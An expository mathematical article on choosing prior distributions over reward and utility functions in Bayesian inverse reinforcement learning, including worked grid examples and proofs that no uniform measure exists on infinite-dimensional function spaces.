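# Prior distributions over infinite-dimensional spaces of reward and utility functions

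## Learning a reward function from behaviour by Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An observer watches a person, animal or machine make choices, assumes that the choices roughly serve some goal, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, high where the agent gains something and low where it loses. Bayesian IRL starts with a probability distribution over candidate reward functions, called the prior, and updates it using the observed behaviour. The result is a second distribution, called the posterior, rather than a single reward function.

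Learning a reward function from behaviour is useful partly because people find it hard to write one down for what they care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine should begin uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) presents Bayesian IRL as a way to implement this proposal. The prior then represents the machine's initial uncertainty, and someone has to choose it before the machine observes any behaviour.

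### Rewards, policies and action values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after an action), a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop, where the state covers the customer's features and basket, the action is the next product to suggest, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

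The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. If the agent enters states $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$, its return is

$$R(s_1)+\gamma R(s_2)+\gamma^2 R(s_3)+\dots$$

and a good policy is one with a high expected return. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state and the expectation runs over the transition probabilities:

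$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-by-three grid in which the agent starts in the top left corner. The goal, in the top right corner, has a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The top centre square is unsafe and has a reward of −30. Suppose that every other square has a reward of 0 and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving right from the start gives a reward of −30 immediately and reaches the goal one step later, so $Q^*(\text{start},\text{right}) = -30 + 0.9\times 10 = -21$. Moving down begins a detour that reaches the goal on the fourth move, so $Q^*(\text{start},\text{down}) = 0.9^3\times 10 = 7.29$, and the optimal policy takes this detour.

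A utility function is more general. It assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of events, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Under the expected utility hypothesis, an agent facing gambles picks the one with the highest average utility. The discounted return above is one utility function on histories. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, describe another, for an agent that gathers gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out, and zero if it does not. This utility cannot be written as a sum of rewards attached to the squares of the maze.

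### From a list of numbers to a function

A reward function on the nine-square grid is nine numbers, one per square. With $N$ states it is a vector of $N$ numbers, and a prior is an ordinary probability distribution over $N$-dimensional space. If the reward also depends on which of $k$ actions the agent takes, the vector has $Nk$ entries.

Many problems have no such list. In a standard control task, a cart moves along a track to balance a pole, and the state includes the cart's position and the pole's angle, which vary continuously. A reward function must give a number to every combination of position and angle. A vector space has dimension $n$ when it takes $n$ numbers, each free to vary independently, to specify a member. It is infinite-dimensional when no finite list of numbers is enough. The space of all such reward functions is infinite-dimensional, because after fixing a function's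 values at any finite number of points, one can still change its value somewhere else.

A utility function can also assign a value to each possible interaction history, and the space of such functions is infinite-dimensional if histories can be any length. An agent with two actions and two possible observations at each step has $4^{10}$, or just over a million, possible histories of ten steps, and infinitely many if there is no limit on length. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, to utility functions of this kind.

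An observer can reduce the problem to finitely many unknowns by restricting the candidate reward functions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used a table of rewards for finite state spaces. For potentially infinite ones, they used a linear approximation in which the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features of the state, so only the weights are unknown. Any reward function that can't be written as such a sum then has prior probability zero, and its probability stays at zero whatever behaviour is observed.

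### Prior, likelihood and posterior

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) set out the model that most later work has kept. Ramachandran and Amir motivate it by remarking that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to single out one reward function, both in principle and because data are scarce. In the model, an expert has a reward function $R$ drawn from a prior $P(R)$, and the observer sees a list of states and the action the expert took in each, $O=\{(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_k,a_k)\}$. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward, rather than, for instance, experimenting to learn about its surroundings, and that its policy does not change over time. Given $R$, the observer can therefore treat the choices as independent and multiply their probabilities.

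What remains is to say how likely an action is under a given reward function. The Boltzmann choice model makes the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q^*(s,a;R))$, which after normalisation is

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\alpha=0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the best action becomes nearly certain. Mistakes are possible at any finite value, but expensive mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior as the normalised product of prior and likelihood:

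$$P(R\mid O)=\frac{P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R)}{\int P(R')\,\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R')\,dR'}.$$

The denominator sums over every candidate reward function and is usually impossible to compute exactly. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing it by using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that here move through the space of reward functions and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Choosing each step requires only the ratio of the posterior at two points, in which the denominator cancels.

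To work through an update on the grid, suppose the observer knows about the goal but not about the top centre square. One candidate reward function makes the square unsafe (−30) and the other makes it harmless (0). The observer gives each a prior probability of one half, sets $\alpha=1$, and sees the expert move down from the start, where the only possible moves are right and down.

| Candidate | $Q^*$ of right | $Q^*$ of down | Probability of moving down | Prior | Posterior |
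|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe square | −21 | 7.29 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Harmless square | 9 | 7.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

If the square is harmless, moving down is a small mistake that loses $9-7.29=1.71$, and an expert with $\alpha=1$ makes it with probability $1/(1+e^{1.71})\approx 0.15$. If the square is unsafe, the expert is almost certain to move down. The posterior probability that the square is unsafe is therefore $\frac{0.5\times 1.00}{0.5\times 1.00+0.5\times 0.15}\approx 0.87$.

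The same step supports a weaker conclusion if the observer considers the expert less reliable. With $\alpha=0.1$, the two likelihoods are 0.94 and 0.46, and the posterior for "unsafe" is only 0.67. A lower prior also reduces the posterior. With $\alpha=1$ and a prior of 0.1 for "unsafe", the posterior is 0.42, and a second independent choice of the same kind raises it to 0.83. A third explanation, that the expert went down because it likes the square below, gets zero posterior probability because the observer did not include it among the candidates.

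When Ramachandran and Amir write out their posterior, they gather the normalising terms into a single constant, including the likelihood's sum over actions, which depends on $R$. Taken literally, their formula would compare the two candidates only by $e^{\alpha Q^*}$ for the observed action. Both candidates give "down" the value 7.29, so the observer would learn nothing from the expert's detour. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the 2007 likelihood an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They write out the sum in their own version, as Bajgar and co-workers do in later ones.

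Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also state the rule in a form that does not need a density. Their prior is a probability measure, which assigns a probability to each set $B$ of reward functions. The posterior probability of $B$ is the integral of the likelihood over $B$ with respect to the prior, divided by the same integral over all reward functions. This form also works for reward functions on a continuous state space, where the "$dR'$" in the integral above has no obvious meaning.

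### From the posterior to a decision

An observer who wants to act on the expert's behalf has to turn the posterior into a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean of the reward function has the lowest expected loss. For any fixed policy, the expected return is a weighted sum of the states' rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the transitions. Averaging the return over the posterior therefore gives the same result as computing it once with each reward replaced by its posterior mean.

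On the grid, we can calculate exactly when the prior changes what the observer does. If $p$ is the posterior probability that the square is unsafe, its mean reward is $-30p$, and going straight through has a value of $9-30p$, against 7.29 for the detour. The detour is better when $p$ exceeds 0.057. If two observers see the same single step and use the same likelihood, but start with priors of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 for "unsafe", the first ends up with $p=0.062$ and copies the detour, while the second ends up with $p=0.032$ and walks straight through.

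With more unknowns, the observer has to sample from the posterior. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues generated 50 steps of behaviour on their version of the grid and treated all nine rewards as unknown, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on each. The posterior mostly gathered around the true values, except at the goal square. The data fitted a positive reward there, but also a mildly negative one, since an expert may head for the exit to escape worse squares. Their method samples action values first and computes rewards from them, because the Bellman equation gives the reward from $Q^*$ in one step, whereas computing $Q^*$ from the reward requires solving the whole planning problem. Bajgar and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that in a discounted MDP each expected reward function on state-action pairs corresponds to exactly one $Q^*$, so a prior over either one determines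 a prior over the other.

The likelihood is also an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues had sixty people recruited online move through a grid with three possible goals. They told one group to collect the reward and the other to show a partner where it was. The second group took routes that revealed the goal early an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the first group. The Boltzmann model describes people who are just doing the task, yet a standard IRL algorithm learned better from those who were showing, so a wrong likelihood does not always make learning worse.

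### Preference judgements and utilities over outcomes

People can also reveal what they value by answering questions. Show someone two courses of action, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and ask which they prefer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the answer as a Boltzmann choice from a set of two. Writing $r(\xi)$ for the total reward of a course of action, the probability of preferring the first is

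$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2\mid r)=\frac{e^{\alpha r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\alpha r(\xi_1)}+e^{\alpha r(\xi_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(r(\xi_1)-r(\xi_2))}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. A common alternative is the probit likelihood, which assumes that the person perceives each total with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and picks the one that seems larger. The probability of preferring $\xi_1$ is then $\Phi\big((r(\xi_1)-r(\xi_2))/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Both curves rise from 0 to 1 and equal one half when the totals are equal. As before, we multiply the prior by the likelihood of each answer and normalise. If the expert on the grid says that she prefers the detour to the straight route, and the totals are discounted returns, the two candidates have the same likelihoods as in the table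 and the posterior is again 0.87.

Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to behaviour that does not look like an answer to a question. They treat switching a robot off as a choice between letting it carry on and making it stay where it is. For demonstrations, the options are everything the person might have done, and the observer has to guess what those were. They warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference, a risk that explicit comparisons avoid.

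Comparisons also suit utility functions, since the two options can be outcomes, histories or gambles, and no MDP is needed. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) treats a person's utility for a given outcome as a random variable with a density, and estimates the distribution from a database of other people's partly revealed utility functions. Few priors are better grounded, but this one requires a fixed set of outcomes and a population whose values resemble those of the new person.

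Halving a utility function does not change the preferences it describes. But *Loudness*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on priors over preference relations, points out that if an agent is uncertain between candidate utility functions, halving only one of them will in general change what the agent does. Suppose two candidates are equally probable. The first gives option A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, and the second gives A 0 and B 0.8. A is worth 0.5 on average and B 0.4, so the agent picks A. Halving the first candidate lowers A's average to 0.25, so the agent picks B. A prior over utility functions therefore sets the candidates' relative scales as well as their probabilities. Choice data constrain scale only relative to the rationality coefficient $\alpha$, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the Boltzmann probabilities as doubling $\alpha$,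 so an observer who does not know one cannot infer the other.

A prior over two candidate reward functions is a pair of probabilities, and a prior over the rewards of nine squares is a distribution over nine numbers. When the state space is continuous, Bajgar and colleagues describe the prior as a stochastic process, which gives a joint probability distribution for the rewards of any chosen set of state-action pairs. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaces the general set of reward functions with a finite sample and updates a probability for each member, as in the table above, but the sample still has to come from some distribution. What can $P(R)$ be when $R$ may be any function, and how much of the posterior comes from that choice rather than from the behaviour?

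## Why no uniform distribution exists over an infinite-dimensional function space

An observer who has no idea what someone values might want a prior that treats all reward functions alike. A uniform prior is the standard choice when there are finitely many states, but a proof of less than a page shows that none exists for functions on infinitely many states.

### What Lebesgue measure provides

Lebesgue measure is length on the line, area in the plane and volume in $\mathbb{R}^n$. It is translation-invariant, which means that shifting every member of a set by the same vector leaves the size of the set unchanged. It also gives every ball a finite size and every non-empty open set a positive size. On the nine-square grid, a shift adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each square's reward. By invariance, the set of reward functions within 0.1 of one candidate is the same size as the set within 0.1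 of any other.

In finite dimensions, "uniform" has a single meaning up to the choice of unit. *Is Lebesgue measure the only σ-finite invariant Borel measure?* (Elekes and Keleti, 2011) presents a proof by R. D. Mauldin that every σ-finite translation-invariant measure on the Borel sets of $\mathbb{R}^d$ is a constant multiple of Lebesgue measure. The Borel sets are the open sets and everything built from them by countable unions, countable intersections and complements. A measure is σ-finite when countably many sets of finite measure cover the whole space.

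Even the real line has no uniform probability distribution. The intervals $[k,k+1)$, for integer $k$, divide up the line. If each has the same probability $p$, the total is zero when $p=0$ and infinite otherwise, so it is never 1. Bayesians still often use Lebesgue measure as an "improper" prior with constant density, which works if the likelihood has a finite integral. For example, if an observer measures one reward as $y$, with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the posterior is normal with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

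The likelihood of observed behaviour often has an infinite integral. In the earlier grid with $\alpha=1$, if the top centre square has an unknown negative reward $r$, the expert moves down from the start with probability $1/(1+e^{r+1.71})$. This probability approaches 1 as $r$ falls, so its integral over all negative $r$ is infinite, and a flat prior on $r$ gives no posterior after this one observation. Bounding $r$, or observing choices that rule out very negative values, can fix this. Both fixes start from a flat prior, which does not exist in infinite dimensions.

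### The impossibility proof

The setting is a separable Banach space $X$. A Banach space is a vector space with a norm, which measures the length of each vector. It is also complete, meaning that every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a member of the space. It is separable if some countable subset has members arbitrarily close to every vector in the space. For example, the continuous reward functions on $[0,1]$ form a separable Banach space when the norm of a function is its largest absolute value. The polynomials with rational coefficients are one such countable subset.

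Suppose $\mu$ is a translation-invariant Borel measure on $X$ that gives the unit ball a finite size. Alexanderian, in *On non-existence of Lebesgue-like measures in infinite dimension*, derives a contradiction from Riesz's lemma, unless $\mu$ is zero everywhere. The lemma concerns a closed subspace $M$ that is not the whole of $X$, and a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1. It guarantees a vector of norm 1 that lies at least $\nu$ away from every member of $M$. To find one, pick any $p$ outside $M$. Since $M$ is closed, the distance $d$ from $p$ to $M$ is positive. Choose $m_0$ in $M$ with $\|p-m_0\|\le d/\nu$ and set $x=(p-m_0)/\|p-m_0\|$. Then for every $m$ in $M$,

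$$\|x-m\|=\frac{\big\|p-(m_0+\|p-m_0\|\,m)\big\|}{\|p-m_0\|}\ \ge\ \frac{d}{d/\nu}=\nu,$$

because the expression in round brackets belongs to $M$ and so lies at least $d$ from $p$.

Let $y_1$ be any unit vector. Applying the lemma with $\nu=\tfrac12$ to the line spanned by $y_1$ gives a unit vector $y_2$ at least $\tfrac12$ away from that line. Applying it again to the plane spanned by $y_1$ and $y_2$ gives $y_3$. In an infinite-dimensional space we can repeat this forever, because finitely many vectors span a finite-dimensional subspace, which is closed and is never the whole space. Each new vector is at least $\tfrac12$ from all the earlier ones. The points $x_n=\tfrac12y_n$ are therefore at least $\tfrac14$ apart, so the balls of radius $\tfrac18$ around them are disjoint, and all of them lie inside the unit ball.

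By translation invariance these small balls all have the same measure $a$. Adding them up gives

$$\mu(\text{unit ball})\ \ge\ a+a+a+\dots,$$

which is infinite unless $a=0$. But if $a=0$, every ball of radius $\tfrac18$ anywhere in $X$ has measure zero, and because $X$ is separable, countably many such balls cover it. The whole space then has measure zero. So either the unit ball has infinite measure or everything has measure zero.

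In $\mathbb{R}^n$ the construction gives only $n$ vectors. Comparing volumes shows that at most $8^n$ disjoint balls of radius $\tfrac18$ (about 134 million for nine rewards) fit into the unit ball. Finitely many equal positive sizes can have a finite sum, so there is no contradiction.

The argument works for a ball of any radius. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke (1992), in *Prevalence*, therefore state the stronger conclusion that on an infinite-dimensional separable Banach space, every translation-invariant measure that is not identically zero gives every non-empty open set infinite size. Without separability, the covering step fails, but a translation-invariant measure that is finite on some ball still gives other balls size zero.

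### Sine waves as reward functions

Let the state be a position $s$ between 0 and 1 along a track, and consider the reward functions

$$f_n(s)=\sqrt2\,\sin(n\pi s),\qquad n=1,2,3,\dots$$

The function $f_1$ rewards being near the middle of the track, while $f_{100}$ alternates between reward and penalty over a hundred short stretches. If the distance between two reward functions is the root-mean-square difference of their values, each $f_n$ is at distance 1 from the zero function, and any two of these functions are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. The sets $B_n$ of all reward functions within 0.5 of $f_n$ are therefore disjoint.

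Adding $f_{100}-f_1$ to every member of $B_1$ produces $B_{100}$, so a uniform prior would give the two sets the same probability, and the same argument applies to all the other sets. If that probability were 0.01, the probabilities of the first 101 sets would add up to 1.01. Any positive value leads to the same problem with enough sets, so the probability must be zero. Countably many balls of the same radius cover the space, so the whole space would also have probability zero, which contradicts its total probability of 1.

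The same sum also constrains non-uniform priors. At most 100 of the sets $B_n$ can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and at most 1,000 can have 0.001 or more. A prior may favour the fiftieth wave over the first, but if it gives any $B_n$ positive probability, the sets for all waves above some frequency must have a lower probability. Even an observer with no opinion about how quickly rewards vary along the track must choose a prior that implies one.

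### Stronger versions of the theorem

The proof above assumed that balls have finite measure. In *Invariant measures in groups which are not locally compact*, Oxtoby (1946) assumed only σ-finiteness and proved the result for groups, which include vector spaces under addition. If a group has a complete separable metric and is not locally compact, it has no nonzero σ-finite invariant Borel measure. "Locally compact" means that every point has a small region around it in which each sequence has a convergent subsequence. As Alexanderian remarks, the vectors $y_n$ in the proof stay at least $\tfrac12$ apart, so no subsequence of them converges.

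Every locally compact group has a non-trivial invariant Radon measure, called Haar measure, such as Lebesgue measure on $\mathbb{R}^n$. A Radon measure is roughly one determined by its values on compact sets. *Radon measures on groups* (1970) proves the converse, that a group with a non-trivial invariant Radon measure must be locally compact. A real vector space is locally compact exactly when it is finite-dimensional, so no choice of norm gives an infinite-dimensional space of reward functions such a measure.

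A measure is quasi-invariant if shifts preserve its sets of size zero. This is a weaker condition than uniformity, which requires shifts to preserve the size of every set. The normal distribution on $\mathbb{R}^n$, for example, is quasi-invariant but not uniform. Feldman's *Nonexistence of quasi-invariant measures on infinite-dimensional linear spaces* (1966) rules out σ-finite quasi-invariant measures in infinite dimensions. Umemura's *Measures on infinite dimensional vector spaces* gives another proof and credits the first to V. N. Sudakov, whose paper appeared in 1959.

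This matters more to a Bayesian than the loss of equal sizes, because observations never raise a prior probability of zero. In finite dimensions, all quasi-invariant measures have the same null sets as Lebesgue measure (Shimomura, 1976, *Some New Examples of Quasi-Invariant Measures on a Hilbert Space*), so observers with such priors agree on what is impossible. In infinite dimensions, every prior gives probability zero to some set that has positive probability after a shift by some $g$. Two observers whose priors differ only by this shift then disagree about what is possible, and no shared evidence can resolve the disagreement.

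*On quasi-invariant measures in topological vector spaces* (Hogbe Nlend, 1997) gives a proof that is easy to follow in an example. Take the continuous reward functions on $[0,1]$, and let $L$ contain those whose reward changes by at most $C|s-t|$ between any positions $s$ and $t$, for some constant $C$. Suppose a quasi-invariant prior gives $L$ positive probability. The function $\sqrt s$ is not in $L$, because it is infinitely steep at 0. For each real number $c$, add $c\sqrt s$ to every member of $L$. These sets are disjoint, since a function in two of them would put a nonzero multiple of $\sqrt s$ in $L$. Quasi-invariance requires every one of them to have positive probability. But there are uncountably many values of $c$, and only countably many disjoint sets can have positive probability, because at most $k$ of them can each have a probability above $1/k$.

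The impossibility result also applies to a prior that gives $L$ probability zero. Every prior on such a space gives some compact set positive measure. Hogbe Nlend's general argument starts with any such set and replaces $L$ with the vector space spanned by a suitable larger compact set.

A measure can still be quasi-invariant under some shifts, meaning that they preserve its null sets. *Translationally Invariant Measure on the Dimensional Vector Space* (Yamasaki, 1980) gives the example of Gaussian measure, the usual substitute for a uniform prior, on the space of infinite sequences. Any shift whose squared entries have a finite sum preserves this measure's null sets. Adding 1 to every entry does not, because if the entries are independent standard normals, their long-run average is almost surely 0 before the shift and 1 after it.

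### Baker's measure on infinite sequences

All these results assume σ-finiteness or something stronger. Baker (1991), in *"Lebesgue measure" on R^∞*, dropped that assumption and built a translation-invariant Borel measure on $\mathbb{R}^\infty$, the space of all infinite sequences of real numbers. Each sequence is a reward function on a countable list of states. The measure of an infinite-dimensional box is the product of its side lengths whenever that product is finite.

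*In search of a Lebesgue density theorem for R^∞* (Cazaubon, 2008) describes how to construct a measure on R^∞. The measure of a set is the greatest lower bound of the total volume over all coverings of the set by countably many boxes of finite volume. The cube with sides of length 1 has measure 1, but the cube with sides of length 2 has infinite measure, and covering it with unit cubes would take uncountably many. Cazaubon proves that a box with positive finite volume must have side lengths that tend to 1.

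A translation-invariant measure on $\mathbb{R}^\infty$ that gives the unit cube volume 1 depends on the unit of reward, even though the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. In $\mathbb{R}^n$, doubling every reward multiplies all volumes by $2^n$, and this factor cancels in Bayes' rule. In $\mathbb{R}^\infty$, the same doubling turns a cube of volume 1 into a cube of infinite volume, so there is no finite factor to cancel.

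The volume of a box of reward functions also depends on the order in which the observer lists the states. Sampedro (2019), in *General Countable Product Measures*, mentions a box with side lengths $e^{1},e^{-1/2},e^{1/3},e^{-1/4},\dots$ The exponents add up to $\ln2$, so the box has volume 2. If the observer lists the same states so that two of the longer sides come before each shorter one, the exponents add up to $\tfrac32\ln2$ and the same box has volume 2.83. Sampedro uses the sequence to show where an earlier construction by Elliott and Morse (1963) departs from the ordinary product. Their measure multiplies the sides longer than 1 separately from the shorter ones and counts infinity times zero as zero, so it gives the box volume 0.

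Because the measure is not σ-finite, the denominator of Bayes' rule can be infinite even when the evidence is informative, and Bayes' rule then gives no posterior distribution. Suppose the evidence bears only on the rewards of the first $k$ states. Choose a small box of values for those $k$ rewards in which the likelihood stays above some positive number. The set of reward functions whose first $k$ rewards lie in this box has infinite measure, because the other rewards can be anything and the set therefore contains infinitely many disjoint shifted copies of a box of positive volume. Integrating the likelihood over this set already gives infinity, so the denominator is infinite.

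Densities also lose their usual meaning. In $\mathbb{R}^n$, averaging a probability density over smaller and smaller balls around a point recovers the density there, for almost every point. Cazaubon tried to prove an analogue for Baker's measure and found that the corresponding limit is zero almost everywhere. Sampedro has since extended product measures of Baker's kind to arbitrary sequences of measure spaces, but the product is still not σ-finite when each factor is the real line.

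### Uniform distributions on a cube

The problem is much easier when every coordinate is bounded. Suppose the coordinates are independent and each is uniform on $[0,1]$. By Sampedro's account, Kolmogorov proved in 1933 that this defines a probability measure on the infinite-dimensional cube $[0,1]^{\mathbb N}$, often called the Hilbert cube, and Kakutani extended the result to all sequences of probability spaces in 1943. The total measure is 1, so an observer can update this prior on evidence in the ordinary way. The prior is also the limit of uniform priors on longer and longer finite lists of bounded rewards.

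The cube is not a vector space, and most shifts move part of it outside its bounds. Exact invariance under shifts would require wrapping each coordinate into a circle, so that a reward just above the maximum became the minimum, which makes no sense for rewards. The modeler also has to choose the bounds, which rule out every reward function outside them.

The choice of coordinates matters just as much. Each coordinate could be the reward of one state, or we could write the reward function on the track as a sum of the sine waves above, $R=\sum_n c_nf_n$, and let each coefficient $c_n$ be uniform between $-a_n$ and $a_n$. If the bounds $a_n$ were all equal, the sum of the squared coefficients would be infinite with probability 1, which is impossible for a reward function with a finite root-mean-square size. So the bounds have to shrink, and how fast they shrink determines how much of the reward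 varies slowly.

The expected squared size of $R$ is $\tfrac13\sum_n a_n^2$. The slowest wave contributes 61% of this when $a_n=1/n$ and 92% when $a_n=1/n^2$. Both priors are uniform on the cube, but they assign quite different probabilities to reward functions on the track.

### Giving up countable additivity

The impossibility proof sums the measures of infinitely many sets twice, once for the balls inside the unit ball and once for the balls that cover the space. A finitely additive probability obeys the addition rule only for finitely many disjoint sets. Under this weaker rule, translation-invariant probabilities exist on every real vector space, and they assign a value to every subset, not just the Borel sets. By contrast, *The nonexistence of certain invariant measures* (Erdős and Mauldin, 1976) shows that no uncountable group, not even the real line, has a non-trivial, σ-finite, countably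 additive invariant measure defined on all its subsets. The proofs that invariant finitely additive probabilities exist rely on a form of the axiom of choice and do not produce an explicit example.

A shift-invariant probability gives every bounded set probability zero, because any number of disjoint shifted copies of the set must have equal probabilities that sum to at most 1. The same argument gives probability zero to the set of reward functions whose values at two given outcomes differ by at most a million. An observer with this prior therefore starts out certain, for any two distinct outcomes and any fixed bound, that the difference in value exceeds the bound.

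Suppose an observer with this prior watches a person choose between two courses of action, and let $d$ be the total reward of the first minus that of the second. The prior gives probability one half to each sign of $d$ and zero to every bounded range. If the person chooses the first option, the likelihood of that answer under the Boltzmann model is near 1 when $d$ is large and positive, and near 0 when it is large and negative, so the posterior puts probability 1 on $d$ exceeding every bound. After one answer, the observer is certain that the person will always choose the same way. If the person then chooses the second option, the likelihood of the two answers together tends to zero as $d$ goes to either plus or minus infinity. Its average under the prior is therefore zero, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. This is a practical problem because people often contradict themselves.

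Conditioning on an exact value causes another problem. Suppose the rewards of two states, A and B, each have this kind of prior, and learning one reward does not change the prior for the other. If the observer learns A's reward, then whatever its value, the probability that B's reward is larger in absolute value is 1. If the observer learns B's reward instead, the probability that A's is larger in absolute value is 1. The prior probability that A's reward is larger in absolute value therefore cannot equal the average of the observer's later probabilities in both cases, because that average is 0 when the observer learns A's reward and 1 when the observer learns B's.

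### "Almost every" function without probabilities

Many theorems need only a notion of which sets are negligible, and Hunt and colleagues define one that is translation-invariant. A Borel set $S$ is *shy* if some measure, positive and finite on some compact set, assigns measure zero to every translate of $S$. A set is *prevalent* if its complement is shy, and a property holds for "almost every" function if it holds on a prevalent set. In $\mathbb{R}^n$ the shy sets are exactly those of Lebesgue measure zero. In any dimension, countable unions of shy sets are shy. In an addendum to *Prevalence*, Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that J. P. R. Christensen had already defined an equivalent notion for separable spaces, called "Haar zero sets".

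The measure in the definition can often be Lebesgue measure on a small subspace, which Hunt and colleagues call a probe. For example, the constant functions can serve as the probe for showing that almost every integrable function on $[0,1]$ has a non-zero integral. Adding a constant $c$ to any given integrable function makes its integral zero for exactly one value of $c$, and a single point on a line has length zero. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) adopts prevalence because infinite-dimensional spaces lack a Lebesgue measure, and uses a version for convex sets, which would also cover reward functions between fixed bounds.

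Prevalence can show that almost every reward function has some property, but it doesn't give the probabilities an observer needs to make a decision. Suppose two policies spend different amounts of discounted time in various states. The reward functions that give them the same expected return form a proper subspace, and every proper subspace of this kind is shy, so almost every reward function makes one policy better. But the reward functions that favour each policy form a nonempty open set, and no such set is shy. Prevalence doesn't assign a probability to either set, so it can't supply the prior that Bayes' rule requires.

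Prevalence can also conflict with priors that people would consider reasonable. Almost every continuous function on $[0,1]$ is nowhere differentiable, so a prior confined to smooth reward functions gives probability 1 to a shy set. Priors over rougher functions have the same problem. Hunt and colleagues prove that every compact subset of an infinite-dimensional space is shy, including the cube of sine coefficients with $a_n=1/n$. On a separable Banach space, any probability distribution puts all but an arbitrarily small part of its probability on some compact set, and hence all of it on a countable union of compact sets. That union is also shy, so for any prior, almost every reward function lies outside some set to which the prior gives probability 1.

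## What independent and flat priors assume as the number of states grows

A flat prior over finitely many rewards avoids the impossibility proof, but the observer's conclusions about a person's values don't converge to anything useful as the number of rewards grows. Suppose the observer divides the track into $N$ short cells and puts a flat prior on the $N$ rewards. This prior exists however large the problem needs $N$ to be. The conclusions should converge as $N$ grows, because the number of cells is a choice about how to describe the track.

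### The priors of Ramachandran and Amir

When an observer has no other information, Ramachandran and Amir suggest drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution. They appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least informative distribution that fits what one already knows. The shape of the shared distribution depends on the problem.

| Prior on each state's reward | What it is meant to express |
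|---|---|
| Uniform on $[-R_{\max},R_{\max}]$ | Complete agnosticism |
| Improper, with constant density everywhere | Agnosticism without a chosen bound |
| Normal or Laplace, centred at 0 | Most states have negligible rewards |
| Beta, with peaks at both ends of the range | Most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones |

The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. At equal standard deviations, a reward has a 13% chance of lying within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero under the Laplace, compared with 8% under the normal. A reward more than three standard deviations from zero is about five times as likely under the Laplace. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm of 2000, which has no stated prior, returns the reward function with the highest posterior density under a Laplace prior when given a complete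 optimal policy.

The Beta prior doesn't quite match its purpose, which is to describe problems with only a few goals. Ramachandran and Amir's density is symmetric about $R_{\max}/2$, so an observer who uses it for a dungeon with 1,000 states expects about 500 of them to have rewards in the upper half of the range. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters would fit such problems better.

### What the observer cannot learn

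All these priors treat the rewards as independent. If the likelihood of the observed choices involves only the rewards of the first $k$ states, the prior factors for the remaining states cancel in Bayes' rule, and the rewards of those states keep their prior distributions. Suppose a person says she would rather stand in cell 500 of the track than in cell 200. The observer learns something about the rewards of those two cells and nothing about the reward of cell 501. Fifty such comparisons can cover all of a track with 100 cells, but at most 1% of a track with 10,000.

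A choice in an MDP can carry more information because its Q-values include the rewards of later states, but it still carries none about states the agent can't reach from there.

Independence also makes an observer who claims to have no opinion about any single state almost certain that the average reward over many states is close to zero. A reward uniform on $[-1,1]$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$, so the mean of $N$ independent rewards has a standard deviation of $0.577/\sqrt N$. This is 0.058 for 100 states and 0.0058 for 10,000. With 10,000 states, the prior probability that the mean exceeds 0.1 is less than 1 in $10^{60}$.

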